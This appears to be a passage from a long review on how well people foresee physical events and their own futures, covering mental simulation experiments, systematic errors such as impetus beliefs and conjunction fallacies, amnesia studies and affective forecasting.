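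A small number of runs gives a rough estimate of how likely a common outcome is. If a tower falls in 7 of 10 runs, the estimated chance of a fall is 0.7, with a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 10), or about 0.14. The true chance under the person's own model could easily be anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.9. This estimate is often good enough for deciding whether to steady the tower.

Rare outcomes are much harder to estimate from a few runs. If an outcome has a 1% chance, the probability that none of 10 runs will include it is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. With five runs, it is about 95%. It takes about 300 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing the outcome at least once. If it does appear in one of 10 runs, its estimated chance is 10%, ten times too high. Ten runs therefore can't reliably distinguish a harmless action from one with a 1% chance of disaster.

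People might get around this by running more simulations when they need to, which Hamrick, Smith and colleagues (2015) tested in *Think again?*. The researchers showed 320 people a ball moving inside a box for about three quarters of a second, then covered the screen and asked whether the ball would go through a hole in the wall. People were right 72.4% of the time. They took about 0.8 seconds to answer when the ball would reach the wall with the hole without bouncing again, and 1.25 seconds when it would bounce twice more first, as we would expect if they were following its path in their heads. They also took longer when the outcome was uncertain, such as when the ball only just went through the hole.

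Hamrick and colleagues explained this by proposing that a person keeps running simulations until one answer leads by a fixed number of runs. A lead of two fitted best. Under that rule, the person answers immediately if the first two runs agree and continues if they disagree.

If p is the chance that a single run gives "in", two runs agree with probability p² + (1−p)², so the average number of runs is 2/(p² + (1−p)²). This is 4 when p is 0.5 and about 2.4 when p is 0.9. The rule is an efficient way to find the more likely answer because it uses fewer runs on easy questions.

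For rare harms, this rule stops too early. If each run has a 1% chance of ending in disaster, the first two runs will both look safe about 98% of the time, and the person will stop there. The rule leads to a prediction of disaster only about once in 10,000 judgments. Predicting safety is correct if the question is whether disaster is more likely than not. But a person deciding whether to take a dangerous action needs to know whether the chance is 1% or practically zero, and finding that out takes many more runs.

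The evidence that people follow this rule is only moderately strong. A model that always ran one simulation predicted people's answers slightly better than the model that used the rule, with correlations of 0.80 and 0.77 respectively. But the one-simulation model couldn't account for why people were slower on some trials than on others with the same number of bounces. People also take longer over many other kinds of close decisions, so slower answers alone don't show that people run extra simulations.

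A person worried about a rare danger can imagine what a particularly hard bump would do, rather than wait for one to turn up in a random mental simulation. This can reveal that a disaster is possible, but not how likely it is. It won't help if the person's mental model leaves out the cause, such as hidden glue holding a block to the table.

### Evidence that people really simulate

A program can give the same answers as people without working the way they do, so researchers have looked for more direct signs that people simulate events. Smith and colleagues describe a 2017 experiment that tracked people's eyes as they watched one ball hit another. When people had to judge whether the first ball had caused the second to go into a goal or prevented it from going in, they looked at where the second ball would have gone if the first had not been there. They did not do this when they only had to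 judge what had happened.

Measuring impact requires the same comparison, and people seem to make it without instructions, at least for a single collision.

According to brain imaging research by Smith and colleagues, certain brain areas respond more strongly when people watch or predict physical events. From activity in these areas, researchers can also tell how heavy an object is and whether a scene is stable, which they have not been able to do from other parts of the brain. The areas overlap with regions that other studies have linked to planning movements and using tools, so physical prediction may be closely connected to choosing actions.

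The ability also seems partly separate from other mental skills. *When it all falls down* reports that the ability is not simply a use of spatial reasoning or working memory.

Brain areas that specialise in physical prediction could work in several ways. *A dedicated mental resource for intuitive physics* argues that people have a separate mental system for intuitive physics, but accepts that the system might use general rules about how objects behave instead of simulation. People can also switch between methods. When they judge how turning one gear will affect another further along a chain, they take longer if there are more gears in between, until they discover a rule that lets them skip the intermediate steps.

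### Prediction from remembered cases

The main rival explanation is that people predict from past cases. Someone who sees a tower recalls similar ones, gives more weight to the closest matches, and expects it to do what they usually did. A related idea is that people learn rules from experience. In an example from *Object geometry serves humans’ intuitive physics of stability*, someone who has seen a half-supported cup fall off a table expects a half-supported plate to fall too.

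The difference matters for the argument from human foresight because its second premise is that people use a general model of how the world works. If they mostly match new situations to old ones, they should predict an action's effects less accurately the less it resembles anything they remember, and their success with everyday objects would be little evidence of how well they can predict the effects of novel actions.

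Relying on memories of similar events works well enough in simple settings. Smith and colleagues cite a model that matched people's performance at judging which of two colliding objects was heavier, using a weighted average of only 50 past collisions. They doubt that the same method could work for towers of blocks, because blocks can be stacked in so many ways that a person will rarely have seen a close match.

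Battaglia and colleagues tested a simple version of the rival account, in which people judge a tower by visible features such as its height and the number and positions of its blocks. Combinations of these features consistently predicted people's answers less well than simulation did, even when all the towers were the same height. They allowed that memory and learned features might still play some part.

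Zhang and colleagues tested a stronger version of the rival explanation by using neural networks, which can learn much subtler patterns. They trained three networks on 200,000 pictures of four-block towers, each labelled with whether the tower would fall, and tested them on towers of other heights without further training.

| Predictor | Three blocks | Four blocks | Five blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
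| People | 76.5% | 68.5% | 59% |
| Simulation program | 72% | 64% | 56% |
| Networks trained on four-block towers | 50.5–52.5% | 88.5–95% | 64–78.5% |

The networks were far more accurate than people on towers of four blocks, but barely better than chance on towers of three, which people found easiest. The networks had apparently learned something specific to pictures of four blocks. Zhang and colleagues concluded that such knowledge doesn't transfer straightforwardly to new situations, and that people and the simulation program are more flexible. The five-block results complicate this conclusion, because the networks still beat people on those towers. The networks could therefore predict some unfamiliar towers accurately, but their failure on three blocks shows that accuracy on familiar towers was a poor guide to when they would succeed.

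The networks also lacked the human bias towards expecting a fall. On stable towers that looked extremely precarious, one network was right 93% of the time, while people consistently expected these towers to fall. This is evidence that people were not judging the towers the way the networks did. It does not rule out every kind of learning from cases, since a person's experience of objects is much more varied than 200,000 pictures of one kind of tower.

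*Probabilistic simulation supports generalizable intuitive physics* (Wang, Jedoui and colleagues, 2024) compared the two accounts across seven kinds of scene, including falling dominoes, objects rolling down slopes and objects dropping into containers. Earlier researchers had usually adjusted a separate simulation to each kind of scene, so it was unclear whether one simulation could cover them all. The 350 participants saw less than half a second of video and predicted whether a red object would touch a yellow area. They were right 81% of the time, from 74% for rolling objects to 84% for dominoes, and tended to make the same mistakes as one another.

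Wang and colleagues tested how well each account applied to new situations. They fitted a simulation program to people's answers on six kinds of scene and used it to predict their answers on the seventh. The correlation was 0.87, the same as when the program had been fitted to examples of every kind. Neural networks trained on six kinds of scene did noticeably worse on the seventh, and many were only slightly better than chance. A method based on visible features, such as position and speed, did fairly well on familiar kinds of scene but failed on new ones.

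The simulation program had the advantage of receiving the objects' three-dimensional positions directly, while the networks had to work everything out from images. Some of the networks' errors may therefore have come from misperceiving the scene rather than from failing to predict what would happen next. The test used networks from the early 2020s, so its results don't show what later video models can do.

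Simulation can also account for predictions about liquids. In an experiment that Smith and colleagues describe, people predicted how much water or honey would reach a bucket after flowing past a series of obstacles. A program that simulated the liquid as many interacting particles gave similar answers, and both the program and the participants distinguished between water and honey. But *Modeling human intuitions about liquid flow with particle-based simulation* leaves open whether people switch from simulation to looser reasoning when a scene becomes too demanding or unfamiliar.

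Overall, simulation explains human predictions in these experiments better than the versions of the memory account that researchers have tested. This supports the premise that people have a general model, at least of everyday physics. But the scenes involved only familiar causes, such as gravity and friction, in new arrangements, so the experiments don't test whether people can foresee the effect of a cause they have never encountered.

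### Choosing an action in the Virtual Tools game

In *Rapid trial-and-error learning with simulation supports flexible tool use and physical reasoning*, Allen, Smith and Tenenbaum (2019) studied people who had to find an action that would work, not just predict whether a tower would fall. Each level of their Virtual Tools game is a small two-dimensional scene. The player picks one of three oddly shaped objects and places it in the scene to get a red object into a green area. Gravity then switches on, and the player can only watch. If the attempt fails, the scene resets and the player can try again.

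The levels require different strategies, such as launching a ball, supporting a platform or tipping over a container. *The Tools Challenge* (Allen, Smith and Tenenbaum, 2019) describes pairs of levels that look almost identical, except that a small change in one makes an obvious solution impossible. In one pair, a small platform in one level blocks a ball that the player could hit directly in the other.

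The 94 participants each played 14 levels and could give up on a level after two minutes. On average, they solved 81% of the levels, and the solution rate ranged from 31% for the hardest level to 100% for the easiest. They needed an average of 4.5 attempts per level, with averages for individual levels ranging from 1.5 to 9.4.

First attempts generally failed. The main results do not include an exact first-attempt success rate, but the averages imply that only about one attempt in five succeeded overall. Players still planned their first attempts. In four of the six pairs of similar levels, these attempts differed reliably between the two versions, because players had noticed a small difference in the scene and changed their plan before seeing any result.

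Some attempts failed because players wrongly predicted what would happen without any action. On one level, a player placed a tool as a bridge for a ball to cross, apparently thinking the ball would start rolling by itself, but it didn't move. The player then realised that something had to launch the ball, but needed several more attempts to find a way to do it and several more to get the placement right. Other players had the right idea immediately and only had to adjust the tool's position.

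Allen and colleagues built a program that combines simulation with trial in a similar way. It first proposes a placement above or below a movable object, since a tool that touches nothing will probably have no effect. It then runs four noisy simulations of that placement and compares how close the red object gets to the green area with how close it would have got without the tool. If the average result is good enough, the program tries the placement in the game. If it has considered more than five placements without finding a good one, it tries the best so far.

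After each simulation or real attempt, the program becomes more likely to propose placements similar to those that worked well. It sometimes returns to its original way of choosing so that it doesn't get stuck on a poor strategy.

The program needed an average of 4.24 attempts per level, close to the human average, and tended to need more attempts on the same levels as people did. Removing any one of its three parts (sensible first proposals, simulation, or learning from results) made it perform significantly worse. In a second experiment with 50 people and ten new levels, the program again matched people well without any adjustment, but the benefit of learning from results was not statistically reliable.

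The researchers also tested a standard reinforcement-learning agent with no simulator. After training on 4,500 randomly generated levels, it solved the test levels at a rate barely above chance. People with no practice on the game did far better, so their general knowledge of physics must have replaced a huge number of practice trials.

But people still needed some trials. Allen and colleagues found no evidence that players were learning new facts about the game's physics. A version of the program that adjusted its estimates of weight, friction and bounciness after each attempt matched people no better than one that learned nothing. Players seem to have learned from failed attempts which placements were worth trying next. Their model of the world was good enough from the start, but too rough to identify the exact placement that would work.

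The game is good evidence for the weak version of the argument, that a model lets an agent skip many trials. It doesn't support the strong version, because players usually failed at first and could rely on the scene resetting. But solving a level takes more precise prediction than avoiding harm, because the red object has to reach a small target. A player who is wrong about exactly where a ball will land may still be right that it won't hit anything fragile.

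Because attempts carried no penalty, players also had little reason to think for longer before acting. *Meta-strategy learning in physical problem-solving* (Allen, Smith and colleagues, 2021) found that people born with limb differences, such as a missing hand, took 3.8 seconds longer than other players before their first attempt and 2.8 seconds longer between attempts. Everyone controlled the game with a mouse, and the two groups were about equally good at this, so the extra time probably went into planning. The paper suggests that these players had learned to plan more because everyday actions took them more effort. They solved about as many levels as the other players and used slightly fewer attempts, a difference of less than a fifth of an attempt per level.

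## Experiments on where physical prediction fails

Many people mispredict the path of a single ball, even though people can often foresee how a tower of ten blocks will collapse. In *Curvilinear motion in the absence of external forces*, McCloskey, Caramazza and Green (1980) asked university students to draw the path of a moving object in several situations, such as a ball shooting out of a curved tube or a ball whirled on a string that is then cut. Seen from above, the ball goes straight in both cases, because nothing is making it turn any more. Over half of the students had striking misconceptions, including many who had taken physics courses, and many drew the ball continuing to curve. Across early experiments of this kind, about 36% of the paths people drew were curved, rising to 49% among people who had never formally studied physics.

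The Christian Science Monitor's *Naive physics* linked the error to a medieval belief that a moving object carries an "impetus" that gradually runs out. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, McCloskey and Caramazza argued that people hold this kind of theory of motion. If so, people do have a general model, as the argument from human foresight requires, but the model is wrong. Even if they apply it carefully to a new situation, their prediction will be wrong.

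Everyday experience does not steadily correct the error. In *Development of intuitive theories of motion*, Kaiser, McCloskey and Proffitt (1986) gave the tube problem to college students and to children aged 4 to 12. The youngest children did as well as the college students, and school-aged children did worse than both. Practice does not guarantee understanding either. Most people have thrown a ball many times, but up to half of the participants in Hecht and Bertamini (2000) believed that a ball keeps speeding up after it leaves the thrower's hand.

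### Drawing a path and catching the ball

People do better on some of these problems when they see the motion or take part in it. Kaiser, Proffitt and Anderson (1985) found in *Judgments of natural and anomalous trajectories* that adults picked the correct path for a ball leaving the curved tube more often when they saw it moving than when they saw still pictures. In *The Motor System Does Not Use a Curvilinear Impetus Belief*, people were more accurate when they had to catch a real ball as it came out of the tube.

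Smith, Battaglia and Vul, in *Different Physical Intuitions Exist Between Tasks, Not Domains*, compared acting with drawing in the same 32 students. On a computer screen, the students watched a ball swinging on a cord. In one task, they moved a bucket to where they expected the ball to land after a knife cut the cord. In another, the bucket stayed still and they chose when to cut. The screen hid the falling ball, so they had to predict its path, and they learned only whether it had landed in the bucket. Afterwards, they drew on paper the path the ball would take if the cord were cut at each of four points in the swing.

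For 24 of the 32 students (75%), a model that used the correct laws of motion with some uncertainty added best described their catching and releasing. Only seven (22%) drew roughly correct paths. A student's drawings were also a poor predictor of where that student would put the bucket. The correlation between the two was 0.17 on average, compared with 0.52 between a student's bucket positions on repeats of the same trial.

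The drawings may have been less accurate because the students had seen the pendulum swing only in the bucket tasks. To test this, Smith and colleagues asked another 67 students to draw paths on a screen, and showed about half of them the swing first. Watching the swing did not make the drawings more accurate. At the top of the swing, where the ball stops for an instant and so drops straight down, 6% of those who had watched the motion drew the right path, compared with 24% of those who had seen a still picture. Those who had watched apparently thought the ball was still moving sideways.

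The researchers suggest that people simulate when they need an exact position, and otherwise use looser rules that they can put into words, such as "it will go down and to the right". They think it less likely that people use the same accurate simulation throughout and lose precision only when they draw the result, since people make similar mistakes when they describe the motion in words.

This is a problem for foresight about important actions, because people often have to state their predictions in a plan or a warning before anyone acts, and someone who would put the bucket in the right place may still write down the wrong path.

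### One moving object at a time

People can usually track three or four visible moving objects, or one or two if they must also remember which is which, according to *Design guidelines for animated data visualization based on perceptual capacity limits*. In *The capacity limits of moving objects in the imagination*, Balaban and Ullman (2025) tested how many objects people can track when the motion is only imagined. Participants watched animated objects start to move, then continued the motion in their minds up to a set point. The nine preregistered experiments had 313 participants in total.

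People's estimates matched the true motion of a single object, but their answers changed substantially when there were two. Balaban and Ullman compared the answers with a parallel model, which moves both objects together, and a serial model, which moves only one at a time. If one ball needs two more seconds to reach its mark and another needs three, someone who imagines both moving together will finish in three seconds. Someone who imagines them in turn, at their natural speed, will need five and will think that at least one ball arrives later than it does. The serial model fitted people's answers best. Ullman said that they had set out to find the capacity of the imagination "and we found that it was one" (*Researchers uncover surprising limit on human imagination*, Harvard Gazette, 2025).

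The other experiments tested more mundane explanations. Difficulty making two responses, noise, and lack of motivation did not account for the limit. It also appeared when the objects passed out of sight in a more natural way, and when the physics was extremely simple. Very strong cues that the two objects belonged together weakened the limit but did not remove it.

Other work has found similarly tight limits. Xu and Franconeri (2015) found that people mentally rotating a simplified molecule could keep only one feature attached to the correct part. Still images may be easier to hold in mind, since a researcher writing in Undark reports that participants' mental images had a measurable effect until they had to hold about three or four at once.

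Being able to imagine only one object's motion at a time matters little when objects move independently, since a person can imagine one and then the next. It matters more when the objects interact. To predict whether two cars will meet at a junction, a person needs to know where both will be at the same moment.

The limit also raises the question of how people judge the block towers. Davis and Marcus (2014), in *The Scope and Limits of Simulation in Cognitive Models*, had already pointed out that a physics program has to move all the blocks of a falling tower together, because a force at one end can affect the other. They contrasted this with earlier evidence that people work through a system of pulleys piece by piece. People may treat a collapsing tower as a single group, judge it by a faster process than deliberate imagining, or not simulate the whole tower.

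### Rating two events as likelier than one

If people predict by running simulations and counting the results, some mistakes should be impossible. Suppose a ball gets hit and then lands on grass in four imagined runs out of ten. It must land on grass in at least four of those runs, so "hit and lands on grass" can't be judged more likely than "lands on grass". Someone who used separate runs for each question might occasionally reverse the order by chance, but the reversals should disappear when the answers are averaged over many people and scenes.

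*Broken Physics* (Ludwin-Peery et al., 2020) found that people can rate two physical events together as more likely than one of them alone, although the combination can't be more likely. Participants saw about 0.7 seconds of video in which a pink sphere fell towards a hole in a field while a cannonball flew across its path. They rated the chance that the sphere would end up on the grass. Separately, with other scenes in between, they saw the same clip, sometimes mirrored, and rated the chance that the cannonball would hit the sphere and the sphere would end up on the grass. In the first experiment, 72% of participants gave the combination a higher average rating than the sphere ending up on the grass.

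| Scene | Participants | Average rating for the outcome alone | Average rating for the outcome and a second condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cannonball and sphere | 60 | 37.4% | 44.7% |
| The same, with three different wordings | 180 | 39.4% | 46.5% |
| Two balls flying out of tubes towards a bucket | 100 | 33.1% | 43.2% |
| One ball that might bounce off a backstop into a tube | 100 | 31.0% | 34.7% |
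| Still picture of a tower with one block of unknown weight | 100 | 40.0% | 44.8% |

This is the conjunction fallacy, which psychologists had already seen in answers to questions about people. In the best-known example, 85% of participants thought that a woman called Linda was more likely to be a bank teller active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. One objection is that people misread the question, perhaps taking "A and B" to mean "B, if A happens". The second experiment used three wordings to test this, and they made no difference. The tower results are further evidence against the objection, because if people had read the question that way, knowing the block's weight should have pushed their ratings well above 50%.

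*A Generalization Test of Conjunction Errors in Physical Reasoning* reports the error in some new kinds of scene but not in others. *Limits on Simulation Approaches in Intuitive Physics* (2021) reports other signs that people don't run a complete simulation. Participants routinely lost track of which object was which and often predicted events in the wrong order.

### Whether people leave part of the scene out

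*Partial mental simulation explains fallacies in physical reasoning* (Bass, Smith and colleagues, 2022) replied that people do simulate, but only the parts of a scene that seem relevant. When people are asked only about the sphere and the grass, they sometimes leave out the cannonball and imagine the sphere falling straight down, but they have to include it when asked about both events.

In symbols, let H be the cannonball hitting the sphere, G the sphere ending up on the grass, and s the probability that a person includes the cannonball when the question doesn't mention it. The rating for the grass alone is then

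s × [P(H)P(G|H) + (1 − P(H))P(G|not H)] + (1 − s) × P(G|not H),

and the rating for both events is P(H)P(G|H).

Suppose that the sphere is above the hole and the cannonball has an 80% chance of hitting it. The sphere lands on the grass 90% of the time if hit and 5% of the time if not. The chance that it is hit and lands on the grass is 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%, and the true chance that it lands on the grass, hit or not, is 73%. But if people leave out the cannonball 13% of the time, their average rating for landing on the grass falls to about 64%, so being hit and landing on the grass seems 8 points more likely than landing on the grass.

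The 13% figure comes from an experiment in which Bass and colleagues showed 60 people 15 versions of the scene, combining five starting positions for the sphere with three paths for the cannonball. Each person rated every probability in the formula, which left s as the only number to fit. The best fit was 0.87. The data can't show whether 13% of people always ignored the cannonball or everyone ignored it 13% of the time.

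As the model predicted, the fallacy depended on the scene. Over all 15 versions, people correctly rated the combination lower than the grass alone, by 5.9 points. In the four versions most like the original experiment, where the sphere started over the hole or its edge, they rated it 9 points higher. The differences the model predicted correlated with those in people's ratings at 0.91.

This is good evidence that omission causes much of the error in this scene, but the explanation is incomplete. The model was typically off by 13 points, more than the size of the fallacy, and people also committed the fallacy in some versions where the model predicted little or none. Omission may well explain the backstop result too, since someone who ignores the backstop will think the ball can't reach the tube. The still tower is harder to explain this way because it contains no moving object to leave out.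 People might have ignored the block's unknown weight, but Bass and colleagues tested only the cannonball scenes.

Still, it is surprising that some people ignored the cannonball, since it was one of only two moving objects on the screen. Apparently the wording of a question was enough to make them do so. The usual question before an action is whether something bad will happen, and that question doesn't name the object that might cause it.

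### Davis and Marcus's objections to simulation

Davis and Marcus accept that people sometimes simulate, but they think simulation is a small part of physical reasoning. They published a critique in 2014 and a longer version with two of the conjunction researchers, *Physics Engines as Cognitive Models of Intuitive Physical Reasoning* (Davis, Marcus and colleagues, 2021). Both papers describe simulation as too weak, because people make good predictions that a simulation could not easily produce, and too strong, because it would make people more accurate than they often are.

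One problem for simulation is unknown quantities, because a simulation has to start from a complete description of the scene at some level of detail. People can make some predictions without one. Someone on the way to a furniture shop can predict that they won't be able to carry a dining table home on a bicycle, even though they haven't chosen the table. A person can also know that an eel in a closed tank will stay there without knowing how eels swim.

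Materials are also hard to simulate. Most people know that scissors won't cut firewood, but engineers would struggle to model well the many ways household tools cut things. The early evidence for simulation came from simpler objects. Battaglia and colleagues motivated their theory with examples such as a branch that might not hold a child and a grocery bag that might tear, but they tested it on rectangular blocks. Davis and colleagues complain that researchers increasingly choose problems that suit physics engines and have almost entirely ignored how objects respond to people's own actions. This is a serious gap in the evidence for the safety argument.

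Containers show how a rule can do better than a simulation. If someone shakes a closed box of objects hard, simulating all the collisions would be very difficult, but anyone who knows that things stay inside a closed container can immediately predict that the objects will still be in the box. Such rules also work over long chains of events. Suppose an airline loses a locked suitcase on its way to Chicago, and it turns up in Dallas three days later, battered but still locked. The owner can be sure that the shirt he packed is still inside, even though nobody knows what happened to the suitcase in between.

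Rules of this kind are valuable for avoiding harm because a sound rule covers every possible run, including rare outcomes that a few imagined runs can easily miss. But the rule's conditions may not hold, for example if the lock is broken.

Scrambled eggs are a case where both methods fail. Davis and colleagues think that someone who had never seen an egg cooked would be very unlikely to predict what heat does to it. The same person could predict that the eggs would fall out of an upturned pan, and might guess that adding blue ink would turn them blue. So people can foresee many effects of actions they have never seen, but usually not effects that depend on an unfamiliar mechanism.

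The "too strong" half of the critique is based on errors like those with the tube and the pendulum. Untrained people make basic mistakes about balance beams, even though a balance beam is physically a kind of block tower. People also can't predict how a gyroscope will move, although it obeys the same laws as the blocks. Davis and colleagues argue that the theory makes no testable general predictions until someone can say which problems people solve with roughly correct physics.

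Defenders of mental simulation have answered some of the objections to it. Bass and colleagues argue that a simulation need not be complete or exact, and that its shortcuts can explain errors that looked like evidence against it. For example, many people think an object dropped from a plane falls straight down, perhaps because they leave out its forward speed. Smith and colleagues explain some of the variation between tasks by how precise an answer each task seems to need.

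Davis and Marcus had anticipated the first reply, objecting that a simulation that can leave things unspecified is hard to distinguish from other kinds of reasoning, such as applying logical rules. That is less of a problem for the cannonball model, which made specific numerical predictions. But the model doesn't predict which objects people will ignore in a new kind of scene, and Bass and colleagues call that an open question.

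Critics and defenders of simulation agree on more than their papers' titles suggest. Davis and Marcus accept that simulation predicts well when the information is complete, a reasonably good theory is available, and the distances and times are moderate. Some defenders accept that people also use rules. In one experiment that both versions of the critique discuss, people predicted which of two targets a bouncing ball would reach first. When every possible path in the layout led to the same target first, they answered much sooner than a simulation would have. How much people rely on simulation is still in dispute, according to *Dynamic tracking of objects in the macaque dorsomedial frontal cortex*, a 2025 study of monkeys.

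People seem to use several methods to predict physical events, which weakens the premise that they rely on one general model. Visualising can still help a great deal. In a study that Davis and Marcus describe, people were asked which of two glasses, one narrow and one wide, filled to the same height, would have to tilt further before it poured. Of 20 people who answered without picturing the glasses, 19 were wrong. People who imagined tilting them did much better.

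### Which errors averaging can remove

Asking more people, or asking one person to think again, reduces some of these errors but not others. Noise is random variation, such as putting the bucket in slightly different places on identical trials. Bias is error in a consistent direction. Omission is leaving out something that affects the result.

If independent guesses have bias b and scatter with standard deviation σ, the typical error of an average of n guesses is √(b² + σ²/n). Suppose that guesses about where a ball will land scatter by 10 cm around a point 6 cm too far to the left. A single guess has a typical error of 11.7 cm. Averaging 100 guesses reduces this to 6.1 cm, and more guesses cannot bring it below 6 cm.

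| Error | Kind | Does it help to average one person's repeated predictions? | Does it help to average over people? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placing the bucket differently on identical trials | Noise | Yes | Yes |
| Drawing a path by a wrong rule of one's own | Individual bias | No | Yes, if other people's rules err in other directions |
| Expecting a ball to keep curving after it leaves a tube | Shared bias | No | No |
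| Imagining two moving balls in turn instead of together | Shared bias | No | No |
| Ignoring the cannonball | Omission | Only if the person sometimes includes it, and the average is still wrong | No, the average is still wrong |

A majority vote can sometimes be right when an average is wrong. If 36% of people draw a curved path and the rest draw the correct one, the vote gives the correct path, but this fails if most people make the same mistake.

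Noise can also produce shared bias. In the pendulum experiment, students couldn't tell how far behind the screen the pendulum was supposed to be, which affected how fast they expected the ball to fall. The model with correct physics included this uncertainty and reproduced many of their systematic errors, such as placing the bucket too close to the centre of the screen. Each student's catching errors had an average correlation of 0.76 with those of the other students, compared with 0.29 for drawing errors. So averaging over people would remove a smaller share of the error in catching than in drawing, even though people were better at catching.

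People can fail to predict an outcome because they don't think of a fact they already know. Davis and Marcus quote the psychologist Rebecca Lawson, an experienced scuba diver who went to fetch lead weight belts from a boat for herself and two friends. Lawson put on one belt, took another in each hand, slipped into the water and sank to the bottom of the harbour. She knew that her own belt left her only just able to float, but did not think of this until she was sinking. She survived by dropping the other two belts.

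When noise makes a person's imagined runs differ, the person can tell that the outcome is uncertain and can wait or look more closely. But if every run leaves out the same thing, the runs will have the same outcome, and the person will feel sure of a wrong prediction.

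## Experiments on imagining one's own future

A person deciding whether to take a job in another city may picture the first morning there, with the office, the new colleagues and the walk from the station. Imagining a specific event in one's own future is called episodic prospection, and people rely on it for some of their biggest decisions. It is open to the same kind of error as the cannonball problem, because anything missing from the imagined scene can't affect the prediction.

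Researchers can't compute a person's future with a physics program, so they usually ask people to predict something about themselves and then wait to see what happens. In most of these experiments, people predict how they will feel after an event or how long they will take to finish a task.

### Building a scene from pieces of memory

The psychologists Daniel Schacter and Donna Rose Addis proposed that people build imagined events from details of remembered ones, an idea they call the constructive episodic simulation hypothesis. Someone imagining a new job, for example, would draw on details of events they remember.

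1. The thought of the job brings back memories, such as the interview and the first day of an earlier job.
2. The person combines details from these memories into an event that has never happened. For example, the manager from the interview now shows the person to a desk.
3. General knowledge of how such days usually go, which psychologists call an event schema, fills the gaps and puts things in order.
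4. Knowledge of the person's own life places the scene in time. According to D’Argembeau (2021), in *Memory, Future Thinking, and the Self*, an imagined scene has no date of its own, so the person has to fit it onto a personal timeline.

If people build memories and imagined events in similar ways, the same things should affect both. In one experiment, D'Argembeau and Martial Van der Linden asked people to remember past events and imagine future ones. The imagined events were generally less detailed, but for both kinds, people reported more detail when the events were pleasant or close to the present. People with stronger visual imagery also reported more visual detail in both.

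People do not always need specific memories to imagine how a situation will develop. Marchetti (2014) notes in *Attention and working memory* that general knowledge of the situation can be enough.

### Evidence from brain scans and amnesia

*What are the essential cognitive requirements for prospection (thinking about the future)?* (Osman, 2014) describes a brain-imaging experiment by Addis and colleagues. They gave people cue words, such as "star" or "dress", and a period to think about, such as the past week or the next year. A region associated with memory for personal events was active whether people thought about the past or the future. *Memory, Imagination, and Predicting the Future* (Mullally and Maguire, 2014) reviews similar findings for a network of regions that includes the hippocampus, which people need to form new memories of events.

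Activity in a brain region doesn't prove that the task depends on it, so the better evidence comes from people with damage there. A patient known as HM could not form new memories of events after surgeons removed parts of his temporal lobes. When someone asked him in 1992 what he would do the next day, he answered "whatever is beneficial."

Demis Hassabis, who later co-founded DeepMind, led the first systematic test (Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues, 2007, *Patients with hippocampal amnesia cannot imagine new experiences*). He and his colleagues asked five patients with damage to both hippocampi and ten comparison participants to imagine ten scenes, including a beach, a market and a possible future meeting with a friend. Participants had to invent something new instead of describing a memory. On a richness scale from 0 to 60, the patients averaged 27.5 and the comparison participants 45.1.

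The patients' scenes were also fragmented. A patient quoted by Mullally and Maguire said, "There is no scene in front of me here." Hassabis and colleagues gave one patient relevant pictures, sounds and smells, but his scenes did not improve, so a shortage of material doesn't seem to explain the fragmentation. Later research found the same impairments in seven more patients.

One of the original five patients, P01, was an exception because he imagined scenes normally despite severe amnesia. Maguire, Vargha-Khadem and Hassabis (2010), in *Imagining fictitious and future experiences*, compared him with Jon, who had developed amnesia early in life. Both men had lost half the volume of their hippocampi, but the remaining tissue became active during scans and may have been enough for the task. The evidence on another patient, HC, conflicts. *From memory to prospection* cites a study in which she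 couldn't generate future events, but *Patient HC with developmental amnesia can construct future scenarios* reports that she can.

Researchers also disagree about what the damage disrupts. Schacter and Addis emphasise recombining details. Hassabis and Maguire propose that the hippocampus builds coherent scenes, which people need for remembering, imagining and finding their way around. Their theory better explains why these patients also get lost and have trouble imagining scenes that aren't set in the future, such as a beach.

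People with amnesia can still do some reasoning about consequences. Marchetti describes a patient, K.C., who could not imagine his own future but made choices about future rewards much as healthy people do. In *Counterfactual thinking in patients with amnesia* (2014), Mullally and Maguire found that patients with hippocampal damage did about as well as comparison participants on two tests of reasoning about what might have been. Osman concludes that memory of personal events is sufficient for thinking about the future but not necessary, and that the accuracy of a prediction depends on the accuracy of the causal knowledge behind it. That conclusion seems right for predicting impact, since someone can know that a bridge will not hold a lorry without picturing the collapse.

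These experiments measured how rich and coherent the imagined events were, not whether they came true. Bulley and Irish (2018), in *The Functions of Prospection*, cite a review of tests of episodic prospection. The most common measure, used in 60% of cases, was what the imagining was like for the person, and the review found that no test had been validated to an acceptable standard. It also isn't certain that people evolved memory for events in order to foresee new ones. Boyle and Brown (2024), in *Why might animals remember?*, treat this as one of several possible functions, none conclusively established.

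### What an imagined scene leaves out

People build imagined events from what they already know. D'Argembeau and Van der Linden found that the vividness of an imagined event depended largely on how familiar its place, people and objects were. A person can vividly imagine a kitchen fire at home, but has much less knowledge to draw on when imagining the failure of an unfamiliar machine. Vividness is therefore a poor guide to how likely or serious a harm is.

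Event schemas mostly contain typical details. A schema for a first day at work includes introductions and a desk, but not a fire alarm going off that morning. Leaving out any particular surprise is usually reasonable because each one is unlikely. But a scene made only of typical details leaves out every surprise, even though the chance that at least one will occur may be high.

The scene also centres on the event that prompted it. Someone imagining the new job probably doesn't think about the dentist, the neighbours or a cold in November, all of which will affect how that autumn feels. The scene usually ends early too, so it includes the first morning at the office but not the two-hundredth, when the office will be ordinary.

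People also imagine pleasant futures more vividly than unpleasant ones, and more often in daily life. This may help them pursue goals, as D'Argembeau suggests, but it is unhelpful when they try to think of what could go wrong.

### Overestimating future feelings

Affective forecasting is predicting how one will feel after an event. Daniel Gilbert, Timothy Wilson and other psychologists have found that people often overestimate how strongly and for how long events will affect their feelings. They call this the impact bias. In the usual experiment, people predict how happy they will be some time after an event, then rate their happiness when that time comes.

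Researchers often report the size of the error as Hedges's *g*, which is roughly the difference between average predicted and average actual feelings, divided by the standard deviation. If happiness ratings have a standard deviation of 2 points, a *g* of 0.5 means that the average prediction was off by 1 point. *Accuracy and Artifact* (Levine, Lench and colleagues, 2012) combined 84 studies with 9,870 participants and found an average overestimate of 0.55. In six studies of events such as romantic breakups and tenure decisions, published by Gilbert and colleagues in 1998, *g* ranged from −0.10 (a slight underestimate) to 1.06.

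*Be optimistic or be cautious?* (2022) also found this bias in an experiment where people made an offer about how to allocate something and predicted how they would feel if the other side accepted or rejected it. They overestimated how good they would feel after an acceptance (6.94 predicted, 6.34 felt) and how bad they would feel after a rejection (6.01 predicted, 5.52 felt). But *Discrete and dimensional approaches to affective forecasting errors* (2024) points out that in other studies people predicted their feelings accurately or underestimated them.

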